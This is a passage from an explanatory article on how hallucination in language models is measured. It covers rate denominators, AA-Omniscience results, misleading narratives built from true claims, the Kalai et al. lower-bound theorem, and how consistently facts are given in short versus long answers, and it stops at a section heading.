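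A measure that counts only false claims would not detect a decline caused by omissions. For example, Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that, on its coding test SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

### What to divide by

Longer answers have no fixed set of unrelated pairs to divide by, so anyone measuring hallucination in them has to choose another denominator, and most of the options can be gamed.

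| Denominator | How a model can lower the rate without knowing more |
|---|---|
| Unrelated pairs | Answer "no relation" more often |
| All questions | Decline more often |
| Questions not answered correctly | Decline more often |
| Claims | Add safe claims |
| Whole texts | Write shorter texts |

AA-Omniscience uses the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

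In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer. It excludes the questions the model gets right, so these figures don't mean that more than half of the models' answers are false.

A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another model and still get a smaller share of all questions wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test, gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Fable is therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, is about 57%.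 Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a lower hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which together imply that it answers about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% incorrectly.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% |
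| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4–5% | 11% |

Fable gives fewer wrong answers than Opus, even though Opus has the lower hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy after Fable, between about 65% and 79%. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it therefore answers about 12% to 21% of all questions incorrectly.

The hallucination rate can even rise because a model has learned something. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10 out of the 40 it didn't answer correctly, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%. The rate is a reasonable measure of a model's willingness to guess but a poor measure of how many falsehoods a user will see.

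The net score combines knowledge and guessing, so two models with similar scores can perform very differently. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported net scores of 42 for Google's Argon and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon's accuracy was 50% and its hallucination rate 15%, while Astra's were 63% and 51%. Astra gave more correct answers but also many more wrong ones. The scores are nearly equal because each wrong answer cancels one right answer, a penalty that Jackson and colleagues chose. A doctor looking up doses would probably want a harsher penalty. Jackson and colleagues also note that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

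The error rate for longer texts also depends on how it is averaged. Ravichander and colleagues calculate the share of unsupported claims in each response, then average the shares over all responses in which the model didn't decline. Suppose one response has 1 unsupported claim out of 2 and another has 2 out of 40. The average of the two shares is 27.5%, but pooling the claims gives 3 out of 42, or 7%. Averaging by response gives a claim in a short answer much more weight than a claim in a long one. To keep a model from looking good by declining, they also report how often it responds and a utility score that gives no credit for declining a request it should have answered.

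Other tests grade the whole text as one unit. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule makes sense for a contract, where one invented clause could ruin an otherwise accurate document, but it gives a text with one such error the same score as a text with ten.

The following invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Two models receive the same five requests for biographies. The table gives the number of false claims out of the total in each text.

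| Request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | 1 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| 4 | 1 of 20 | Declined |
| 5 | 0 of 20 | Declined |

Four different hallucination rates follow from these outputs.

| What the rate counts | Model A | Model B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, out of all claims | 4% | 20% | A |
| Texts with an error, out of texts written | 80% | 33% | B |
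| Texts with an error, out of all requests | 80% | 20% | B |
| Texts with an error, out of requests without a fully correct text | 100% | 33% | B |

Model A's error rate is one-fifth of model B's when measured per claim, but much higher when measured per text. An editor who checks every sentence might prefer A, because it leaves fewer corrections to make and answers every request. Someone who publishes the texts without reading them might prefer B, although B's one bad biography is mostly false.

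### When every claim is true

Some errors don't appear in any of these rates because no single claim is false. Suppose a newspaper reports that a city auditor found money missing, and that the mayor then fired the auditor. A summary that mentions the firing before the missing money makes it look as though the auditor turned on the mayor after losing the job, even though both statements are true. A similar error can occur when a model merges two people with the same name. Each claim is true of one of them, so a verifier that looks up the claims separately may find support for them all.

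Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether automatic checkers detect such errors. Their benchmark, MontageLie, consists of deceptive narratives assembled only from truthful statements. They tested language models that judge a text as a whole and methods that verify it fact by fact. Both had AUCs below 0.65, not far above guessing. The fact-by-fact methods could hardly have done well, since they ignore how the facts depend on one another. The weak results of the whole-text judges are more worrying, because those models were given the complete narrative. But Zheng and colleagues built the narratives to deceive, so their results don't measure how often models write this way unprompted.

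Researchers disagree about whether a misleading arrangement of true claims counts as hallucination. It doesn't under Liu and colleagues' definition, which requires a false claim. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) covers a wider range of failures, separating fabrication, which produces false content, from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", in which true statements mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Examples of the last include misleading summaries and selective evidence. *RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the individual statements are true.

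That definition describes the problem well, but applying it is much harder than counting false claims because a grader has to work out what a reader would conclude. *JANUS* (2026), which tests how models distort factual material when they have a goal, draws on research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers both affect how people interpret a message. Checking each claim separately would miss these effects.

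Checking claims against each other as well as against a source might improve detection. *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* turns a response into a graph that links facts through shared entities, so that a program can reason about claims that are far apart in the text. This might expose a biography that merges two people, if some details conflict. It would help less with selective emphasis, where the claims can all be true and consistent.

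## Does the theory linking generation to classification close the gap?

The rates of wrong labels and false claims have different denominators, so we can't convert one into the other by arithmetic, though a mathematical proof might still connect them. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors on a particular yes/no classification task imply errors in the text a language model generates. This is weak support for applying hallucination research on classification to free text, because the task in the proof is very different from choosing a relation label, and the proof's bound on generation errors can become useless when a text contains many facts.

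### The Is-It-Valid task

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts, which leaves out gibberish. They divide it into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood, while "I don't know" belongs to V. They assume the training data contain no errors, to show that a model would generate some anyway.

In the Is-It-Valid task, a classifier decides whether a single text belongs to V or E. Half of the test texts come from the same source as the training data, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E.

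The classifier uses the language model's probabilities, without asking the model a question. It accepts a text as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors.

Suppose the plausible texts all have the form "X was born on 3 May", for ten people and 365 dates. Then V has 10 members, E has 3,640, and the threshold is 1/3,640, or about 0.0275%. The source of the training data mentions all ten birthdays equally often, but the training data happened to include only eight of them. The model gives each of those eight statements a probability of 10% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 730 statements about the other two people. Each of the 730 gets about 0.0274%, just below the threshold.

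The classifier therefore accepts the eight birthdays the model has seen and rejects everything else, including two true statements. Those two make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the classifier is wrong on 10% of the whole test. When the model generates statements, 19.9% of them are false, about twice the classifier's error rate.

### Why the factor is two

The theorem holds for any model and any error-free source of training data:

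err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the share of the model's texts that are errors. On the right, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate, and |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. The last term, δ, is the gap between the chance that the classifier accepts a text from the model and the chance that it accepts one from the training source. In the birthday example both chances are 80%, so δ is zero and the minimum error rate is 20% − 0.3% = 19.7%.

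The proof has four steps.

1. The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. Suppose it accepts k of the errors in E and rejects a share m of the texts from the training source. Each kind of text makes up half of the test, so 2·err_iiv = k/|E| + m.
2. The classifier accepts a text only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates the k accepted errors with a combined probability of at least k/|E|.
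3. The model generates rejected texts with a probability of at least m − δ, because the model and the training source differ by only δ in how often the classifier rejects their texts. Some of this probability belongs to valid texts. But there are at most |V| of those, each with a probability of 1/|E| or less, so they account for at most |V|/|E|. The rest, at least m − δ − |V|/|E|, belongs to errors.
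4. Adding the errors from steps 2 and 3 gives err ≥ k/|E| + m − |V|/|E| − δ. By step 1, the first two terms equal 2·err_iiv.

Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. δ is a much weaker check because it uses only one threshold, and even a model that gives every text the same probability passes it. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small. If a model put too little probability on the texts above the threshold, scaling all those probabilities up slightly would improve its predictions, so training should make that change.

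A model can avoid errors entirely if δ is allowed to grow. In the birthday example, the model could give 12.5% probability to each of the eight birthdays it has seen and never mention the other two people, so it would make no false statements. The classifier would still be wrong on 10% of the test, but δ would rise to 20% and the bound would fall below zero. Answering "I don't know" 20% of the time would have the same effect.

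### Facts that appear only once

To get a number out of the theorem, we need to know the classifier's error rate. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can infer from other facts. They use the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

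The singleton rate, the share of a sample that appears only once, matters because it is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Alan Turing devised this estimator. With a singleton rate of 20%, about a fifth of further birthday examples would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The true date could be any of 365, so the classifier does no better on these questions, on average, than a coin toss. Its overall error rate is then at least about 10%, and doubling that gives 20%, the same as the singleton rate.

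The full theorem allows for questions and for "I don't know" answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration.

| Training examples (N) | Subtracted for the number of wrong dates | Subtracted for sample size | Minimum error rate |
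|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 points | 32.9 points | None |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 8% |
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18% |
| 10 billion | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 19% |

In their introduction, Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Their theorem's lower bound approaches 20% only for very large datasets. If 20% of the facts appear once but there are fewer than about 330,000 training examples, the theorem guarantees no minimum hallucination rate.

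For large datasets, the bound is nearly as strong as it could be. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple calibrated algorithm that memorizes every answer it has seen. For other questions, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound of 18% could be raised by only about two percentage points.

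Kalai and Vempala (2024) had proved an earlier version of the result, without questions or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. One of their examples is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but when a model uses the same probabilities to generate whole sentences of this kind, they are nearly always made up.

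Kalai and Vempala's argument concerns facts that a model has to remember. They see no clear statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about a document it has been given, because one could check each output against the document and filter out the mistakes. Relation extraction is a task of this kind. The sentence about Kirkaldy states that she was born in Baltimore, so it doesn't matter how often her birthplace appeared in the training data. The singleton rate may help explain false biographies written from memory, but it doesn't explain why untuned Qwen asserted relations between unrelated pairs.

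### Where relation labels fit

The main theorem is no use for true/false questions. With only one wrong answer, the threshold is 1/1, and no probability can exceed that. The classifier rejects everything, and the bound comes out at zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for multiple choice, with one correct answer per question and no abstention:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt(G)

C is the smallest number of options on any question. G is the family of classifiers we can build from a given type of model by changing its parameters and the threshold. opt(G) is the lowest Is-It-Valid error rate of any classifier in G.

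SciERC has seven relations and a no-relation label, so C is 8 and the factor is 1.75. If the best classifier in the family were wrong on 10% of the Is-It-Valid test, the model would choose the wrong label at least 17.5% of the time. The factor is 1 for two labels and about 1.95 for TACRED's 42.

This proof uses a random threshold between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts each answer with the probability the model gives it. On correct answers, the classifier is wrong as often as the model is, which adds err/2 to its error rate. On wrong answers, the model's total probability of err is spread over at least C − 1 options, which adds at most err/(2(C − 1)). Summing the two and rearranging gives the theorem for the error averaged over thresholds, and the best threshold can't do worse than that average.

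A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, shows how a limited model can make opt(G) large. Such a model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of", and again to complete the same sentence beginning with "He". It uses only the words "out of", so it can't tell the two sentences apart. Its best classifier and the model itself are therefore both wrong half the time.

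In the multiple-choice theorem, choosing a relation label is the generation task, so a wrong label on SciERC counts as an error on the left-hand side of the inequality, just as a false birthday does in a biography. The right-hand side concerns a yes/no check on labels for SciERC and on biographies for biography writing. The theory connects each task to its own validity check, but it doesn't connect relation extraction to biography writing. A model could stop making mistakes on SciERC without changing either side of the inequality for biographies.

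The validity check also differs from asking the model "Is this statement true?" The reply to that question is another generated text with its own probability. A model could assign a false birthday a high probability and still answer "no" when asked whether the date is right. A benchmark of yes/no questions therefore doesn't measure err_iiv.

### Low classification error, frequent false statements

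Even if we could measure err_iiv, a low value would not guarantee that a model generates few false statements. Suppose a model knows all ten birthdays from the earlier example but has also learned a false one. It generates the false statement half the time and divides the other half evenly among the ten true ones. The classifier accepts all the true statements and only one of the 3,640 errors, so it is wrong on 0.014% of the test even though half of the model's output is false. δ is zero because the classifier accepts everything that the model or the training source produces. Error-free training data would discourage such a model, but real data contain many popular falsehoods.

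The classifier scores so well here because the test selects errors uniformly at random, so the error a model is most likely to make rarely appears. Detection is harder in practice because detectors must catch errors that were likely enough for the model to write, and these probably look much more like true statements than random errors do.

Invented references may be an example of errors that the singleton rate doesn't predict. Most publications appear many times in training data, in CVs, indexes and other papers, so their singleton rate should be low. But language models are notorious for making up references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't contradict the theory, which gives only a lower bound on the error rate. They suggest that a neural network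 may store titles less reliably than a database.

### From one date to a whole biography

Most of the examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* are single factual questions. In the discussion, Kalai and colleagues say that a request for a biography also fits the framework if any response containing a falsehood counts as an error. They add that considering "degrees of hallucination" would be natural in such cases. The *Nature* version analyzes an abstract set of errors, which avoids the difficulty of responses with several vague claims.

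Under this definition, the theorem bounds the share of texts with an error, not the share of false claims. A text with an error might contain only one false claim. If each text contains 20 claims and at least 18% of texts contain an error, we can conclude only that at least 0.9% of the claims are false.

A bigger difficulty is that the bound can become uninformative for longer texts. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses uniformly among the 365 dates, each date gets a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and is wrong on half of the test. For this short answer, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 99.7%, which matches how often the model is wrong.

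Suppose the same birthday appears in a biography with 20 such facts, and the model always gets the other 19 right. Only one of the 365²⁰ possible biographies is entirely true. The model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 in which those 19 facts are correct, so it still makes an error 99.7% of the time. But the threshold is now about 1 in 10⁵¹, so the classifier accepts the true biography, which has a probability of 1/365. It also accepts 364 false ones, but these are a negligible share of all possible errors.

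| | One birthday | Biography with 20 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Possible errors | 364 | About 10⁵¹ |
| Classifier's error rate | 50% | Practically 0% |
| Minimum error rate from the theorem | 99.7% | Practically 0% |
| Share of outputs with an error | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The model lacks the same knowledge in both cases, but the theorem gives a useful bound only in the first. Most of the random errors in the biography version of the test have nearly every fact wrong, so the classifier can reject them without knowing the birthday. We could restore the bound by counting a biography as plausible only if it gets the 19 known facts right, since the theorem allows any choice of E. But we would then need to know in advance which facts the model has learned.

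Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by assuming that each document contains at most one fact. They also define calibration over pieces of information instead of strings of words, because any fact can be worded in many ways. Both choices simplify the mathematics, but the first excludes ordinary biographies, which contain many facts.

Mixing different kinds of request creates another problem. When there are several prompts, the term |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt:

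max|V_c| / min|E_c|

A true/false question has one wrong answer. A biography that may include or omit each of 20 facts has more than a million valid versions, even ignoring differences in wording. If a test contains both, the term is over a million and the bound is vacuous, even if only one true/false question appears among thousands of biography requests.

The theorem holds for any set of prompts, so we could apply it to the biographies alone. The ratio would then be tiny, because false biographies vastly outnumber true ones. But we would then have one bound for the closed questions and another for the biographies, and the theorem doesn't relate the two.

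### Base models and chat assistants

Even for single questions, the bounds concern base models, while most people use models that have been trained further. Further training can make δ large, which makes the bounds weak or vacuous. According to the *Nature* version, aligned models should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala and the 2025 paper both cite OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 as evidence that base models are calibrated. The charts show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterward. But they come from a multiple-choice test, and Kalai and Vempala note that their theory is about a different kind of calibration. So the empirical case for a key assumption about text generation depends on whether multiple-choice results carry over to open-ended text.

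The theory also doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out in a plain-language summary for OpenAI that models can abstain when they are uncertain. Their paper gives the example of a system that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They attribute the hallucinations that remain after later training mainly to benchmarks that reward guessing, and this argument about incentives doesn't depend on the bound.

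Xu (2025), by contrast, argues in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that hallucination is inevitable, partly because a system that answers only from memory wouldn't be very useful. If we tell a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, we expect it to work out 1 × 2. Any system that generalizes like this can generalize wrongly, and Xu argues that no amount of past data guarantees success in a changing world. The two positions are largely compatible. A model can avoid false statements by saying less, and the disagreement is mostly about whether such a model would count as a solution.

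### Accuracy and coverage

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas have studied this trade-off directly, as have Kleinberg and Mullainathan. Kalai and colleagues summarize this work as showing that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either generate some invalid texts or fail to produce some valid ones.

This trade-off has no obvious counterpart in relation extraction, where the test supplies every pair and each pair needs one label. The closest case is a program that always answers "no relation", but measuring recall shows how many relations it misses. Free text has no complete list to measure recall against, so a model can look more accurate just by writing about fewer things.

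*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that are allowed to keep making errors at a fixed rate. An adversary reveals the valid strings of an unknown language one at a time, and the algorithm has to produce further valid strings. For any error rate above one half, the paper constructs a collection of possible languages for which that rate is the lowest achievable. An algorithm can reach this rate while covering half of the valid strings, so covering fewer wouldn't reduce its share of errors. These are worst-case constructions, so the rates don't predict how often ordinary language models make errors.

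*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers limited memory instead. It models a system that stores a set of facts and later decides whether a given statement is one of them. With too little memory, the system must sometimes accept a false statement or reject a true one. The paper's bound includes a classic result as a special case. If true statements are rare and the system never rejects one, it needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact to keep the share of false statements it accepts to ε. That is about 6.6 bits for 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%.

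The analysis also covers classifiers built from a model's generation probabilities, such as the one in Is-It-Valid. The analysis offers a possible explanation for invented references, since a model could lack the memory to store even facts that appear many times in its training data. But it is a theory of yes/no decisions about single statements, so it doesn't describe how a model selects which 20 statements to put in a biography.

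### A test with small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the share of training facts that appear only once. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts from IMDb. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of facts appearing once from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated. As that share increased, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

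The hallucination rate rises with the share of facts seen once, as the theory predicts. Where that share is highest, the hallucination rate is only half as large, so if the bound holds, miscalibration must account for the rest. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration also rose. They used the inequality as a guide instead of testing it strictly, because the exact relationship varied with the model and the data.

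They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times to make the models overconfident about them. In the smaller T5 model, this cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. GPT-2's design is closer to that of most current chat models, so the 40% reduction may not apply to them.

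Miao and Kearns measured errors in two ways on the same models. In prompted recall, the model completed a phrase such as "[Name]'s birthday is", and a program checked its most likely answer. In free generation, they counted the false statements the model produced without a prompt. They stress that a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

The two measures changed differently in the smaller T5 model. With ordinary training, prompted errors kept falling slowly while hallucination in free generation stayed high. Late repetition sharply reduced hallucination, but prompted errors dipped only slightly before returning to about their previous level, so the prompted test alone would not have shown most of the change.

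The free-generation test used no prompt, so the model selected the person to write about as well as the details, which limits the comparison. Miao and Kearns think that repetition works by moving probability toward facts the model has learned with high confidence, and they warn that a model may produce the repeated facts too often. It could then hallucinate less just by writing about familiar people, which it couldn't do if a user asked for a biography of a particular person.

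## Do models that answer closed questions correctly also state the same facts correctly in longer text?

In Miao and Kearns's experiment, a small model improved a lot at free generation but barely improved when prompted for single facts. To see how closely the two abilities are linked in ordinary models, researchers ask for the same fact in different formats. Models usually lose accuracy when researchers remove the multiple-choice options and the model has to produce the answer itself. They usually lose accuracy again when they have to state several facts in a longer text, such as a biography.

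### From options to a short answer

The options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
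| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra ones. The extra options were supposed to make guessing harder, but the fine-tuned model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. These scores show how much the options reveal, not how much models normally rely on them. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may not use such clues.

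Chandak and colleagues measured the effect of the options more directly by using competition mathematics problems, because a program can reliably check written answers to them. They tested Qwen2.5-7B in several formats and compared each result with the program's check of the model's written answer. The table gives the agreement as Scott's π, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

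| Test and grading method | Agreement with the program's verdict |
|---|---|
| Pick the option the model finds most probable, without listing the options | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judge each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Written answer, graded by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Written answer, compared with a reference answer by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |

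In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice and the program gave different results, the model got the problem right with options and wrong without them. Judging each option separately gave nearly the same average accuracy as written answers (about 50% compared with 52%), but a π of 0.43 means that these two methods gave different results on more than a quarter of the problems. A model can therefore get the same score on two tests while getting different questions right.

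In answer matching, the method with an agreement of 0.97, the model is given only the question, and a second model checks whether its answer means the same as the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues also tested this on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and had people grade the written answers. The best recent matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other.

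The answer format also affected how the models ranked. Among 17 models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to write their answers, while some open-weight models, such as Gemma-3 27B on MMLU-Pro, fell considerably. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy dropped by over 20% across models.

These comparisons use only questions that are clear without the answer options and have a single correct answer. That requirement removed more than half of the original questions and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. It also rules out requests for a biography.

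### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

Those models are now old, but Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar problem in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested each with ten questions, some with four answer options and some with none. They counted a fact as "encoded" if the model could usually supply it when given the article text that came before it, and as "known" if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it.

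The two models had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model passed each test 90% of the time, independently of the others, 99% of the facts would count as encoded and only 66% as known.

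Reversing the questions gives better evidence. For example, a model might be asked where Oasis played their first gig or, in reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the same direction as the source text, but only 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models tested did noticeably worse in reverse, and nine did better. The multiple-choice scores therefore did not show a weakness that appeared in the written answers.

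Letting GPT-5 reason before answering reduced the gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2. The difference between recognizing and recalling a fact may therefore be smaller in models that reason by default, at least for short answers.

Changing a model can also widen this difference without much effect on its multiple-choice score. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered a model's score on written trivia answers from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. Written answers had to match exactly, so part of the drop could come from correct answers that were worded differently. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found a similar pattern in pruned models, which had some of their internal connections removed to make them smaller. The rate of choosing the right option but failing to produce the answer was 28.1% for Qwen3-8B and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini.

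### Why some researchers stay with multiple choice

Multiple choice is still useful for testing whether a model's answers are stable, because nobody needs to interpret them. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi tested 16 models on eight benchmarks, changing details of the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the options. They call it "prompt multiplicity" when different versions of a prompt give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

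Two models had almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions.

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions on which the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% |

Llama-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points across prompts, but its choice changed on most of the questions. Some of its correct answers were therefore probably lucky guesses. Testing more prompts can increase the share of questions with a changed answer, because a single different answer is enough for a question to count.

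In free text, random and persistent errors need different remedies. If a model's answer changes whenever the options are shuffled, repeated sampling can expose its uncertainty. If it always gives the same wrong answer, someone has to check it against an outside source. According to Ganesh and colleagues, most errors on TruthfulQA are persistent, while far more of those on Med-HALT are random.

They stayed with multiple choice because grading free text usually requires a language model as a judge, which may have its own errors, biases and inconsistencies. They wanted to isolate the model under test first, though they acknowledge that free text is closer to how people use these systems. Their reason is good for biographies but less convincing for short factual answers, because answer matching now agrees well with human graders.

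Their results are also weak evidence of how stable written answers would be, because the models in this study never wrote any. A program recorded the option whose wording had the highest probability under each model, adjusted for length. In the mathematics test described above, results from a similar method had almost no relation to whether the model could write the correct answer. Calderon and colleagues tested different phrasings with written answers and found no significant effect, but they compared overall score distributions, which could stay the same even if many individual answers changed.

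### From one question to five

In SLAQ, a test from Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, models are asked for the same facts singly and in groups of five. The test covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones, with one group of facts per topic. The five-question prompt about the Punic Wars, for example, covers when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what he crossed Italy with.

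OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from the articles, and the researchers checked them by hand. They tested 16 models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade each fact. Most models got 30–50% of the facts right in both short answers and longer text. All but the two smallest did better on the short questions.

For nearly every model, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong for 73–78% of the facts. This sounds like strong agreement, but a good deal of it would happen by chance. Suppose a model gets 45% of the facts right when asked separately and 40% right in long answers. If the two results were unrelated, they would still agree on 51% of the facts:

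0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.51

Cohen's kappa, which is similar to Scott's π, corrects for chance agreement. With 75% observed agreement and 51% expected by chance, kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or about 0.5, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. These figures imply the following results for 100 facts:

| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer | Total |
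|---|---|---|---|
| Right when asked separately | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Wrong when asked separately | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

In this example, a fact that the model gets right in a closed question has a 67% chance of being right in the long answer, compared with 18% for a fact it gets wrong. The short answer is a useful predictor, but about a third of the facts the model gets right there are still wrong in the long answer.

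Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that the similar agreement across models reflects an intrinsic property of language models. However, similar raw agreement can hide weaker consistency in less accurate models. A model with about 25% accuracy in both formats would reach 63% agreement by chance, so 75% agreement would give it a kappa of only about 0.3.

They also report a "signed alignment" score, which is the share of facts right in both formats minus the share wrong in both. It was negative for every model, which they describe as their most critical finding. The score always equals the sum of the two accuracies minus 100%. In the example above, 30% − 45% and 45% + 40% − 100% both give −15%. A negative score therefore means only that the model's average accuracy across the two formats is below 50%, and doesn't measure consistency.

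Grading errors may also make the models look less consistent than they are. The grader's labels matched a human's on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of facts in long ones. If its errors were independent, a perfectly consistent model would appear consistent only about 88% of the time. Grading errors could then account for roughly half of the observed inconsistency.

The long-answer score doesn't separate false claims from omissions either, because the grader marks a fact as wrong if the answer leaves it out. SLAQ therefore measures how reliably a model supplies the requested facts, which is related to hallucination but broader.

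Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also examined the internal activity of four small Qwen models. They compared 120 facts that the models got right in both formats with 120 that they got right in only one. The internal components that mattered most were more similar between formats when both answers were right, and a classifier using this similarity separated the two groups with about 76% accuracy. But when only one answer is right, the two answers usually contain different words, which could itself make the internal activity less similar.

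### Does accuracy fall later in the answer?

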